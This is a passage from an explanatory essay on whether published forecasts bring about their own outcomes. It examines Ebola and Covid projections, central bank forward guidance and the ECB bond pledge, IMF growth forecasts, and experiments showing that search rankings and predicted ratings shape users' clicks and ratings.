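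In Lofa County, where Liberia's outbreak began, cases started to fall in the second half of August, before the CDC released its projection (Sharma et al., 2014, *Evidence for a Decrease in Transmission of Ebola Virus*). By 1 October, just over a week after the release, the count for the two countries was already a fifth below the projection. Ebola takes about six days on average to cause symptoms, so most people who fell ill that week had caught it before the release. Slow reporting by Liberia's overstretched clinics may explain part of the shortfall, but the projection's release can't explain much of it.

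Much of the foreign help also arrived late. *The New York Times* reported in April 2015 that the 11 treatment units built by the American military in Liberia had treated a total of 28 Ebola patients, and that nine of the units had never had one. Help mattered more in Sierra Leone. *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone* (Kucharski et al., 2015) estimated that extra treatment beds prevented about 57,000 cases there, including unreported ones. That is only about 4% of the gap between the projected 1.4 million cases and the number that probably occurred, and some of those beds would have existed without the projection.

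The CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) lists treatment units, home care kits, education and changes in behaviour as reasons the agency replaced its estimates. The list is reasonable, but it doesn't separate what foreigners paid for from what Liberians and Sierra Leoneans were already doing themselves.

Meltzer and colleagues also projected what would happen if the share of patients in treatment units rose from 10% in late September to 70% by late December. In that scenario, the two countries would have had 1,335 new reported cases a day at the peak. One week at that rate would have produced about 9,300 cases, three-quarters of all those reported between 1 October and mid-January. The real epidemic was much smaller than the model projected even with prompt action. Either people changed their behaviour faster than the scenario assumed, or the model overestimated how fast Ebola would spread.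 Under either explanation, the projection deserves little credit for ending the epidemic.

### Report 9 and the British lockdown

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published its ninth report on Covid, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The team simulated individuals infecting one another at home, at school, at work and in the community. They assumed that each case would at first infect 2.4 others on average, and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

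| Scenario | Deaths in Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining their households, and distancing for people over 70 | about 250,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
| Suppression: isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone and school closures, over two years | 8,700 to 39,000 | no figure given |

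The figures in the top row became famous, although Ferguson and colleagues called that scenario unlikely and expected people to change their behaviour even if governments did nothing. The middle row mattered more for policy, because Britain was planning to mitigate the epidemic. Even under the best version of that plan, patients would have needed at least eight times as many hospital beds as Britain could provide in an emergency.

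Two years later, the United Kingdom had recorded more than 160,000 deaths within 28 days of a positive test, and the United States almost a million deaths. These totals don't test any of the scenarios, because governments changed their policies repeatedly, more infectious variants appeared, and vaccination began in December 2020.

The British government had seen similar figures well before Report 9 came out. For this section, the projections count as public from when people with the power to act on them saw them, even if newspapers had not. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson (2023) told the country's official Covid inquiry that on 3 March SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, considered projections of deaths and hospital demand. Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had made these projections independently and reached similar conclusions.

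At first the modelling may have steered officials away from a lockdown. On 25 February SAGE discussed an Imperial paper showing that very strict measures would delay the epidemic until the measures ended. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, worried that the delay would push the epidemic into the winter, when hospitals are busiest. For the next two weeks SAGE asked for modelling of milder measures that would flatten the peak without causing a second one.

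Officials also seemed not to believe the numbers. SAGE considered Imperial College's *Timing and local triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020) on 5 March, and the government's page for the paper describes its results as a "reasonable worst case". Ferguson thought the assumed death rate of about 1% was likely rather than a worst case. On 10 March he asked officials from the prime minister's office whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He was not yet calling for a lockdown, and wrote that day that the cure could be worse than the disease.

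The turning point came on 13 March, when Ferguson asked the health service's representatives at SAGE whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation plans, and they said no. The first systematic hospital data were also arriving. The next day the government's chief scientific adviser asked for slides comparing mitigation with suppression, which Ferguson believes ministers saw on 15 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* also gives 13 March as the date by which it was clear that the existing approach could overwhelm hospitals. The government advised people to distance themselves on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

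The modelling therefore very probably influenced the decision, but publishing Report 9 added little to what ministers already knew. Without Imperial's projections, they would still have had the other team's figures, the hospital data and the news from Italy. The modelling plausibly brought the lockdown forward by some days, but Britain would probably have taken some action without it.

A few days could still have mattered. The Inquiry says that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. If the modelling prevented a further week's delay, it could have saved at least as many lives, since infections were still rising. But the 23,000 is also a modelled figure, and Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that it came from Ferguson's own team. It therefore can't independently confirm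 that the team's earlier warnings saved lives. Johnston also reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculation as fact.

### Government orders and private caution

A projection can reduce infections by persuading a government to impose restrictions or people to be careful on their own. In Britain the two overlapped. The Premier League suspended its football matches on 13 March, three days before the government advised everyone to keep their distance. But many people remained unconcerned. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* quotes a letter complaining that London's shopping areas and public transport were still busy, sent to the prime minister the day before he announced the lockdown.

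Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), separated the two effects using mobile phone records of visits to American businesses. They compared businesses in the same local area on opposite sides of a boundary, where only one side had a stay-at-home order. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and the orders accounted for only 7 of those points. Visits had started to fall before the orders, and fell further where more people had died of Covid.

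This is good evidence that private caution kept most customers away, at least in the United States that spring. It doesn't show that lockdowns had little effect on infections, because shopping is only one way to catch a virus, and an order in one county may also alarm people in neighboring counties. The study also doesn't show that projections caused the caution. Customers responded to reported deaths, which they would have heard about even if no one had published a model.

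*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson et al., 2020) comes closer to testing the effect of a projection. The researchers randomly assigned 3,610 people in the United States and Britain to see a high expert estimate of how many people each case infects, a low estimate, or neither. People who came to think the virus was more infectious were less willing to keep their distance from others, perhaps because they felt they would catch it anyway.

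The experiment measured only what people said they were willing to do, and it tested estimates of infectiousness rather than projections of deaths. But if the result holds more widely, an alarming projection could make the outcome it predicts less likely through its effect on ministers and slightly more likely through its effect on the public.

### Models in which people react

A simple way to include caution in a model is to let contact between people fall as reported deaths rise. Write r for the average number of people each case infects, and D for daily deaths per million people. An invented example, starting from the 2.4 in Report 9, is

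r = 2.4 / (1 + 0.14D).

With no deaths, r is 2.4 and the epidemic grows quickly. At 10 deaths per million people a day, or about 650 a day in Britain, r is 1 and the epidemic stops growing. If people were half as sensitive to deaths, so that each daily death per million lowered r by 0.07 instead of 0.14, the epidemic would keep growing until deaths reached twice that level. Because people die weeks after infection, the public becomes cautious late and relaxes late, so such models often produce repeated waves.

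Projections that allow for people becoming more cautious are not always less alarming. In a paper of 9 March 2020, another Imperial professor, Steven Riley, urged the government to abandon mitigation. Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020) later revealed the paper. According to Ferguson, Riley assumed that frightened people would slow the epidemic without stopping it, leaving hospitals overwhelmed for up to 18 months. Riley also assumed that an infected person would be four to five times as likely to die when hospitals were full. On these assumptions, he projected 400,000 to 1.7 million deaths. Ferguson agreed that modelling such reactions was important, but thought that past epidemics did not support the assumption that they would last so long.

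British modellers had little help with this problem. Hallett (2025) reports in *Core decision-making and political governance* that links between SAGE's modelling and behavioural science groups were "non-existent initially", and that similar divisions reappeared during the 2022 mpox outbreak.

There is some evidence that including behaviour improves forecasts. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) compared the models research teams submitted to the CDC during the pandemic. Those that projected how people would react tended to be more accurate over long periods. A very simple model of this kind did about as well as the best of the others at forecasting up to 20 weeks ahead. Teams that included behaviour may also have been better modellers in other ways, which would exaggerate the apparent benefit.

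*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) tested three ways of including behaviour in epidemic models, using data from the first Covid wave in nine places. One model used mobility data, and the other two simulated how people respond to danger. None was consistently best, but one of the simulated versions often matched or beat the mobility-data model. This suggests that a reasonable guess about people's responses can be as useful as tracking their movements. The study doesn't show how much either approach improves on ignoring behaviour, since all three models included it.

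A flexible model can also produce a very uncertain forecast. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* describes a 2014 model that, unlike the CDC's, let hospital treatment and safe burial change over time. In mid-October, when the epidemic in Liberia was already shrinking, the model still left it unclear whether even hospitalizing 99% of patients could contain the outbreak.

All these models let people respond to the epidemic, but none includes the effect of publishing its own results. To include that effect, a modeller would also have to know how ministers and the public react to a projection. Forecasters in other fields rarely know how people will react to their forecasts either.

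### When "people acted on it" is an excuse

When a projection turns out far too high, the modeller can always say that people acted on it. This defence is easier to check if the modeller published projections for several courses of action. If the government then follows one of them, the projection for that course should be roughly right. Publishing several projections can also limit a forecast's influence.

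Sweden, which never ordered people to stay at home, provides such a check. *Intervention strategies against COVID-19 and their estimated impact on Swedish healthcare capacity* (Gardner et al., 2020) adapted Imperial's approach to Sweden and projected about 96,000 deaths under the country's existing strategy. By the end of July, when the first wave was over, Sweden had recorded fewer than 6,000. A change of policy can't explain this sixteenfold error, because the government largely kept to the strategy that the projection assumed. Either Swedes were more careful than the model assumed, or the virus spread less easily.

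Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths was still not absurd. Ferguson points to Bulgaria, which lifted most of its restrictions in 2020 and reimposed few of them when infections rose. It lost 0.25% of its population in November and December, and another 0.2% the following spring. The same total share of Britain's population would be about 290,000 people, although Bulgaria's hospitals and the health of its people differ from Britain's. Hundreds of thousands of British deaths were a realistic danger, but the exact number depends on how careful people would have been without orders, which no one can observe.

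Politicians can use the same excuse, because almost any policy looks successful compared with a scenario in which nobody did anything. On 29 March 2020, President Trump cited the projection of 2.2 million American deaths while extending federal advice on distancing, and said the country would have done a very good job if it kept the total between 100,000 and 200,000.

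## Does central bank guidance make itself come true?

Central banks usually want their statements about the future to come true, and they control part of what those statements describe. Their public statements about likely future policy, called *forward guidance*, can change the cost of borrowing. A central bank sets a very short-term interest rate, but households and companies mostly borrow for years at a time, at rates that depend on what lenders expect the short-term rate to be. If the short-term rate is 1% this year and lenders expect 3% next year, a two-year loan costs about 2% a year, plus a margin for risk. If the central bank convinces lenders that the rate will stay at 1%, the loan costs about 1% a year plus the margin, even though today's short-term rate hasn't changed.

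Expected inflation also affects borrowing, wages and prices. Someone who borrows at 3% while prices rise by 2% a year pays a real interest rate of about 1%, so people who expect more inflation have a reason to borrow and spend sooner. Workers who expect higher prices ask for higher wages, and companies that expect higher costs may raise their prices. An inflation forecast could therefore be self-fulfilling. Central banks came to rely on these effects after 2008, when their short-term rates fell to about zero and could not go much lower.

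### Forecasts and promises

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, distinguish forecasts from promises. In *Delphic* guidance, named after the Greek oracle, a central bank says what it expects to happen and how it will probably respond, but remains free to do something else. In *Odyssean* guidance, it commits itself, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast.

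People can read the same central bank statement as a forecast or as a promise. In January 2012 the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) said it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low until at least late 2014. People who took this as a forecast might have spent less, because it implied that the economy would stay weak for almost three more years. But if they took it as a promise to keep rates low even after the economy recovered, they had a reason to spend more.

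A promise to keep rates low after a recovery is hard to believe because the central bank will later want to break it. The promise raises spending today, but once the economy recovers, keeping rates low brings no further benefit and risks inflation. People who foresee this will doubt the promise from the start, and only the central bank's reputation holds it to its word.

Charles Evans, then president of the Chicago Fed, proposed a promise the public could check. The Fed would keep its interest rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. The Fed adopted a similar rule in December 2012, with thresholds of 6.5% and 2.5%, and did not raise rates until December 2015. That doesn't prove the Fed waited because of its promise. Inflation was below the Fed's 2% target for most of that time, so it might have waited anyway.

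### Do forecasters learn from the Fed?

Investors pay attention to central bank guidance. Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson measured how interest-rate futures prices changed within 30 or 60 minutes of a Fed statement, when little other news was likely to affect them. They found that statements changed expected future rates and government bond yields even when the current rate was no surprise. Campbell and colleagues found the same for corporate bonds, so guidance also affects what companies pay to borrow.

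Campbell and colleagues found that between 1994 and mid-2007, when the Fed unexpectedly signalled higher interest rates, professional forecasters predicted lower unemployment and higher inflation. Higher rates should have the opposite effects, because they reduce spending. The researchers concluded that forecasters took the signal as evidence that the Fed knew the economy was stronger than it looked.

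In *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2018), Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson found a similar pattern in forecasts of economic growth. They built a model in which the Fed's announcements change people's beliefs about the economy as well as about interest rates. Economists call this the information effect. If the effect is large, a promise of low rates can make people more pessimistic about the economy, which partly offsets the stimulus the promise was meant to provide.

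Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson disagree in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (2023), arguing that the Fed and the forecasters are both reacting to the same public news. Suppose forecasters answer a monthly survey on the 3rd, and good employment figures come out on the 5th. On the 20th, the Fed signals higher rates than investors expected, because investors had underestimated how strongly it would react to those figures. In the next survey, forecasters lower their unemployment forecasts because of the employment figures, but they appear to be responding to the Fed. Measuring futures prices over half an hour doesn't solve this, since the forecasts are still a month apart.

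When Bauer and Swanson accounted for news that came out before each announcement, they found little or no information effect. Their survey of the forecasters themselves supported this finding. In *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis* (2017), Campbell, Fisher and colleagues instead attributed the whole puzzle to Delphic guidance, using direct measures of what the Fed knew and the public did not. But such measures may also include public news that the Fed's staff had taken into account and the surveyed forecasters had not. Bauer and Swanson's explanation is more convincing for most of the pattern, because it doesn't require the Fed to know much that private forecasters do not. Both sides accept that Fed statements change expected interest rates, but they disagree about what forecasters learn about the economy.

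### Why distant promises look too powerful

Economists often estimate the effect of guidance with New Keynesian models, in which prices adjust slowly and people plan far ahead. In the simplest version, spending today depends equally on the real interest rate in every future quarter:

spending today = −s × (r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …),

where r₀ is this quarter's real interest rate, r₁ is next quarter's, and so on, s is how sensitive spending is to interest rates, and everything is measured as a difference from its normal level.

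With s = 1, cutting the annual rate by one percentage point for a single quarter raises spending by 0.25%. If the cut happens now, the rise lasts one quarter. If the central bank promises now to make the same cut in five years, spending rises by 0.25% at once and stays there for 21 quarters, until the cut is over. Inflation in the model depends on spending in the current quarter and all later ones. If each quarter counts 1% less than the one before, the promised cut immediately raises inflation by about 19 times as much as a cut today would. If the central bank's rate is stuck at zero in the meantime, the extra inflation also lowers the real interest rate, which raises spending and inflation further.

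The model implies that a promise about 2031 is 19 times as powerful as a rate cut today, which is implausible. Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson named this result the "forward guidance puzzle". The model overstates the promise's effect because it assumes that everyone hears the promise, believes it, and can borrow freely against future income. Real households may have no savings to spend early, want to keep their savings in case they lose their jobs, or never hear of the promise.

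An experiment on American consumers suggests that attention is part of the explanation. In *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues gave people 22 pieces of information about interest rates and inflation. News about interest rates this year and next strongly affected their expectations, but news about later years had no further effect.

The forward guidance puzzle is a reason to be cautious about estimates of what guidance achieved. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues estimate that the Fed's guidance in the first years after the financial crisis produced worse results than a simple policy rule would have, but that from late 2011, when the Fed began to name dates, it raised economic activity and brought inflation closer to target. They report that the puzzle does not explain their results. Still, their estimates rely on a comparison with an economy simulated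 in their model.

### Telling households and companies about inflation

In *Monetary Policy Communications and their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2019) tested how official figures affect ordinary people's beliefs. They surveyed nearly 20,000 Americans, who on average thought the Fed's inflation target was about 3.4%, when it was 2%. The researchers then gave randomly chosen groups different information, such as the target, the Fed's inflation forecast, the latest inflation rate, the Fed's full statement or a newspaper article about it.

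A single official figure lowered expected inflation by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points on average. The full statement had no larger effect. A *USA Today* article about the same meeting had only about half the effect, although it was much easier to read. The researchers think people discounted it because they distrust newspapers. More than half of the official figures' effect was gone after three months, and all of it after six.

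The latest inflation rate had almost the same immediate effect as the Fed's forecast, though the forecast's effect lasted slightly longer. People seem to have responded mainly to an official number close to 2%, whether or not it was a forecast.

The researchers also had records of what many of these households bought. Expecting inflation to be one percentage point higher raised everyday spending by about 0.9% over the following months. But it made people about 1.5 percentage points less likely to buy a house, a car or another expensive item, perhaps because many households associate inflation with hard times. So it is unclear whether raising households' inflation expectations would increase their total spending, as central banks with interest rates stuck at zero have hoped.

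Outside experiments, guidance can change people's expectations only if they hear it. In August 2020 the Fed announced that it would aim for inflation of 2% on average, which meant letting it run above 2% for a while after a period below. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues surveyed Americans every day around the announcement for *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*. The share who had heard news about monetary policy rose very slightly and fell back within days, and those who had heard the news were no better than others at identifying the new strategy.

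Companies may matter more than households because they set prices. Since 2012 the Bank of Italy has told a random two-thirds of the companies in a quarterly survey the recent inflation rate just before asking what they expect. *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2018) used this as an experiment. When the reported rate was one percentage point higher, companies that saw it expected inflation to be 0.57 points higher over the next year and 0.35 points higher about four years ahead, the survey's longest horizon.

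Companies that expected more inflation raised their own prices somewhat, used more credit and employed fewer people. When the European Central Bank's interest rate was at its lower limit, they raised prices by more and did not cut jobs. The effect on prices is self-fulfilling, but the companies saw past inflation rather than a forecast, so the study is about what happens once expectations have changed. The effect on credit is less clear. Ropele, Gorodnichenko and Coibion matched the survey to detailed loan records in *Inflation Expectations and Corporate Borrowing Decisions* and found that companies with higher expectations paid higher interest rates but did not want more loans overall.

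### "Whatever it takes"

In July 2012 investors feared that Spain and Italy might default or leave the euro. Their two-year government bonds yielded about five and four percentage points more than Germany's, respectively, according to a speech by ECB executive board member Cœuré (2013), *Outright Monetary Transactions, one year on*. On 26 July the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, told a conference in London that the bank was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro" (Draghi (2012), in *Verbatim of the remarks made by Mario Draghi*). The ECB gave details of its plan on 2 August and 6 September. Under Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), it could buy unlimited amounts of a country's bonds with one to three years left to run if the country's government accepted a programme of reforms.

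Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen (2017), in *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*, measured how yields changed in the two days around each of the three announcements. Italian and Spanish two-year yields each fell by a total of about two percentage points. Share prices across the European Union rose by about 13%. Five years later, the ECB had still not bought any bonds under the programme.

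Cœuré said that the ECB had faced a "bad equilibrium", in which the expectation that a country would leave the euro could raise its borrowing costs until it had to leave. Miller and Zhang, in *Saving the Euro*, use a 1988 model by the economist Guillermo Calvo to explain how a promised ceiling on interest rates can prevent this outcome.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Investors lend to a government for a year, want to earn 2% on average, and lose half of what it owes them if it defaults. The government has a 2% chance of default if it pays 6% interest or less, and a 20% chance if it pays more. With p as the expected chance of default, investors charge the interest rate i that satisfies

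(1 + i) × (1 − 0.5p) = 1.02.

If lenders expect a 2% chance of default, they charge 3% interest, and at that rate the chance of default is 2%. If they expect a 20% chance, they charge about 13%, and the chance is then 20%. Both outcomes are equilibria, like the two self-confirming election polls.

Now the central bank promises to buy any bond at a price that gives a yield of 5%. The government never has to pay more than 5%, so its chance of default can't rise to 20%. Investors who understand this are happy to lend at 3%, and nobody wants to sell to the central bank at the lower price that a 5% yield implies. If investors believe the promise, it works without the central bank having to buy any bonds.

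The promise would be expensive if the government had a 20% chance of default even when paying 5% interest. Investors would sell their bonds to the central bank, which would on average lose about 5.5% of what it paid for them. A central bank therefore has to judge whether high interest rates are causing the risk of default or only reflecting it.

A central bank's promise to buy bonds in a crisis is a kind of insurance, and investors will pay more for an insured bond even if there was only ever one equilibrium. Wolff therefore goes too far in arguing, in *The OMT programme was justified but the fiscal union question remains*, that because the ECB did not have to buy any bonds, the problem must have been one of multiple equilibria.

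Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to separate the reasons for the fall in yields. Italy could not convert its dollar bonds issued under foreign law into a new lira, so those bonds reflected only the risk of default. The researchers used the bonds of safe companies, and insurance against those companies' default, to estimate the fear that a country would switch to a new currency. They attributed the rest of the fall to "segmentation", meaning that too few investors were willing or able to hold a country's bonds. The table combines OMT, under which the ECB bought no bonds, with an earlier programme under which it did.

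| Share of the fall in yields due to | Italy | Spain | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less fear of default | 30% | 42% | 40% |
| Less fear of a new currency | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| Less segmentation | 70% | 43% | 36% |

These estimates don't fit the ECB's account well. Draghi and Cœuré both emphasised the fear of a break-up of the euro, but that fear accounts for none of the fall in Italian yields and only a small part of the fall in Spanish yields. Much of the fall came from reduced segmentation, which can happen simply because investors expect a large new buyer. Less fear of default could mean that the pledge had removed a bad equilibrium, or that investors now expected richer countries to bear some of the losses. The pledge clearly lowered borrowing costs, and it plausibly worked so well because it stopped a self-fulfilling panic, but the fall in yields doesn't show how much of the danger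 had been self-fulfilling.

### Guidance since the pandemic

In 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia set a target for the yield on three-year government bonds, first 0.25% and later 0.1%. Investors tested this pledge in October 2021, when inflation rose faster than expected and they stopped believing that rates would stay so low. The yield rose far above the target, and the bank chose not to buy enough bonds to bring it down. It dropped the target in November. Investors were reacting to a change in the economy rather than panicking.

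The Reserve Bank of Australia had said it did not expect to raise its interest rate until 2024 at the earliest. It raised the rate in May 2022, and its governor, Philip Lowe, later apologised to people who had taken out mortgages because of the forecast. The bank had meant the date to depend on the economy, but many borrowers took it as a promise. Their extra borrowing would have added to demand, which, if anything, made the forecast slightly less likely to come true.

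Other central banks had similar trouble. In September 2020 the Fed said it would keep rates near zero until employment had recovered and inflation was on course to exceed 2% for some time. It began raising them in March 2022, when consumer prices were rising by about 8% a year. In June 2022 the ECB said it intended to raise rates by a quarter of a percentage point in July, but raised them by half a point.

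Central banks have since promised less. The ECB now sets interest rates meeting by meeting, and in early 2026 it still said it would not commit to any path for them in advance. In August 2025 the Fed dropped its strategy of making up for periods of low inflation. Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump chose in January 2026 to lead the Fed, argued in 2025 that forward guidance has little use in normal times.

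### Optimistic forecasts and later recessions

Beaudry and Willems (2022), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, studied International Monetary Fund growth forecasts for 189 countries between 1990 and 2016. Countries with over-optimistic forecasts were more likely to have recessions, budget problems and difficulty paying for imports and foreign debts in the following years. An optimistic forecast might instead be expected to help bring about the growth it predicts, since confident people spend and invest more.

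Debt seems to be the reason. Suppose a government plans to collect 40% of national income in tax and spend the same amount, expecting the economy to grow by 3% a year. If growth is only 1% and the government sticks to its spending plans, by the fifth year it is borrowing about 4% of national income. Households and companies can make the same mistake. The American Economic Association's *How do overly optimistic growth forecasts affect a nation's economy?* gives the example of Portugal, where the government and the private sector borrowed heavily in the early 2000s because they expected closer ties with the rest of Europe to bring growth. But the global financial crisis also contributed a lot to Portugal's troubles, and its borrowers could have been optimistic even without the IMF's forecasts.

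To separate the effect of forecasts from the effect of the circumstances that produced them, Beaudry and Willems used differences between the IMF's mission chiefs, the officials who lead its work on each country. Some chiefs are consistently more optimistic than others, and the IMF moves them between countries partly at random. A country can therefore get a more optimistic forecast because of who wrote it.

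This is better evidence than a comparison of optimistic and pessimistic forecasts, but mission chiefs also advise governments. An optimistic chief may approve a looser budget as well as publish a higher forecast, so some of the later damage may come from the advice. If the forecasts themselves are responsible, they are self-fulfilling while people are borrowing and spending, then self-defeating once the debts come due.

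## Do recommender systems create the preferences they predict?

Recommender systems are programs that choose and order what people see in online shops, video sites, music services and social media. They predict how likely a user is to click on each item, buy it or watch it to the end, and put the most promising items first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a prominent position itself makes a visitor more likely to watch a video. The predictions are self-fulfilling whenever a better position brings more clicks. Recommender systems usually don't show their predictions to anyone, but users see the resulting order, so the predictions count here as public forecasts.

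Suppose two videos are equally appealing, and either one gets 20 clicks per 100 visitors in the top place and 10 in the place below. By chance, the system predicts 11 clicks for video A and 10 for video B, so it puts A on top. A then gets 20 clicks and B gets 10, which seems to confirm that A is better. If the system had predicted slightly more clicks for B, the results would have seemed to confirm that B was better. This happens even if nobody believes the forecast, because people click on what they notice.

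A recommender system's effects on clicks, ratings and lasting preferences each need separate evidence. A person may click on a film because it is at the top of the page, give it four stars because the site predicted four, and never want to see another like it.

### Eight versions of the same music chart

Download counts are a simple form of recommendation, since they show visitors what earlier visitors chose. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how these counts influenced choices on a website known as Music Lab. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw no download counts. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting from zero,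 so they could compare how the same songs did in each.

In every world, popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among visitors who saw no download counts. Which songs were popular also varied between worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who saw no counts, first in one world and 40th in another.

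The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors who saw download counts were shown a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. The inequality and the disagreement between worlds were both greater with the column. This may be because the counts were easier to compare, or because people tend to start at the top of a list.

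*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and separated the decision to try a song from the decision to download it. Other people's choices affected which songs visitors tried. Once visitors had heard a song, its popularity made no difference to whether they downloaded it, so popularity did not make them like the song more.

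In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) then tested what happens when the displayed popularity is false. After a chart had formed, they inverted it for some of their 12,207 participants, showing the least downloaded song with the most downloaded song's count, and so on through the list. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered, and the inverted chart as a whole did not last. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the inverted chart led them to try worse ones.

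*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can work. Many people pick whatever is most popular, but some pick the best option, and their choices give later visitors a reason to pick it too. Recovery requires enough people to find the better option. A visitor can scroll to the bottom of a list of 48 songs, but few will find a video that a platform has ranked below a million others. Salganik and colleagues also expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

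### Moving a search result down one place

A search engine's ranking is a set of predictions about which pages will be useful. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much the ranking itself affects what people click. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the page appeared, causing a delay too short for the volunteers to notice. From September 2023 to January 2024, the extension recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

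| Change to the page | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| Top result moved to second place | Its share fell from 43% to 24% |
| Top result moved to third place | Its share fell by 27 points, to about 16% |
| Second result moved to third place | It lost 39% of its clicks |
| Top result moved to second place, with advertisements and shopping boxes also on the page | It lost 66% of its clicks |

The last row covers only searches that normally bring up a shopping box, about 3% of the total, and compares them with the same kind of page without the boxes and advertisements. This comparison is relevant to the EU's case against Google. In 2017 the European Commission fined the company €2.42 billion for ranking rival price-comparison services lower in its results while displaying its own in a prominent box, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

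Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated Google's *performative power*, which is the largest average change in users' behaviour that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm. Their estimate is a lower bound because they tried only a few mild changes. Moving an ordinary Google result from second place to first raises its clicks by nearly 80%. The effect of position seems smaller for advertisements. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised its clicks by about 21%.

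The first result got the most clicks in every arrangement, so raw clicks alone would have seemed to confirm each order. The same problem arises when a system learns from its own results. But the ranking also contained real information, since Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there.

The researchers recruited the volunteers personally or by email, so the sample may not be typical. However, the European Commission's evidence from Britain showed a similar effect for a drop of two places. A more important limit is that people trust the first result because it is usually good, so an engine that kept putting worse pages first would lose some of that trust and some of its influence. An earlier experiment on Bing ended after a week because users reacted to the poorer results.

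The exact figures are out of date because Google has placed AI-written summaries above many of its results since 2024, and people who read the summary may not click on anything.

### Ratings drift towards the prediction

A rating should be better evidence of a person's preferences than a click, because people usually rate an item after trying it. But many sites used to show users a predicted rating before asking for their own. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked users of a film recommendation site to re-rate films. Users were consistent when they saw no prediction, but when the site showed one that was a star above or below their old rating, they tended to move towards it. They had seen the films some time earlier, though, and may have used the prediction to help them remember.

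Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, avoided this problem by having people watch something new. They had described the same three experiments in a 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*. In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy. The researchers invented two ratings, 4.5 and 1.5 stars out of 5, and told some people that a recommender system had predicted they would give the episode the higher rating, and others the lower.

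| When viewers saw the prediction | Average rating after a prediction of 4.5 | Average rating after a prediction of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as being in early development | 3.08 | 2.83 |

Viewers who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars. The gap in the top row is 0.71 standard deviations, fairly large for this kind of experiment. The gap in the bottom row is only 0.16 and could be chance, so people were not simply copying any number they saw.

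The middle row shows that the prediction affected ratings about as much when people saw it after the episode had finished, so it can't have changed how much they enjoyed watching. More likely, people were unsure how many stars to give an episode they had mildly enjoyed, and they used the prediction as a starting point.

The second experiment used a real recommender system and moved its predictions up or down by 1.5 stars. People shown the raised predictions gave ratings about half a star, or 0.53 standard deviations, higher than people shown the lowered ones. Showing an accurate prediction made no difference to ratings compared with showing none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes with predictions altered by various amounts, and each star added to the prediction raised their own rating by about 0.35 stars on average.

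The feedback strength here is 0.35, meaning that a prediction one star too high raises the user's rating by about 0.35 stars. The error then appears to be about 0.65 stars instead of one, so the system looks about a third more accurate without having learned anything about the user. Adomavicius and colleagues later found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a number weakened this effect but did not remove it.

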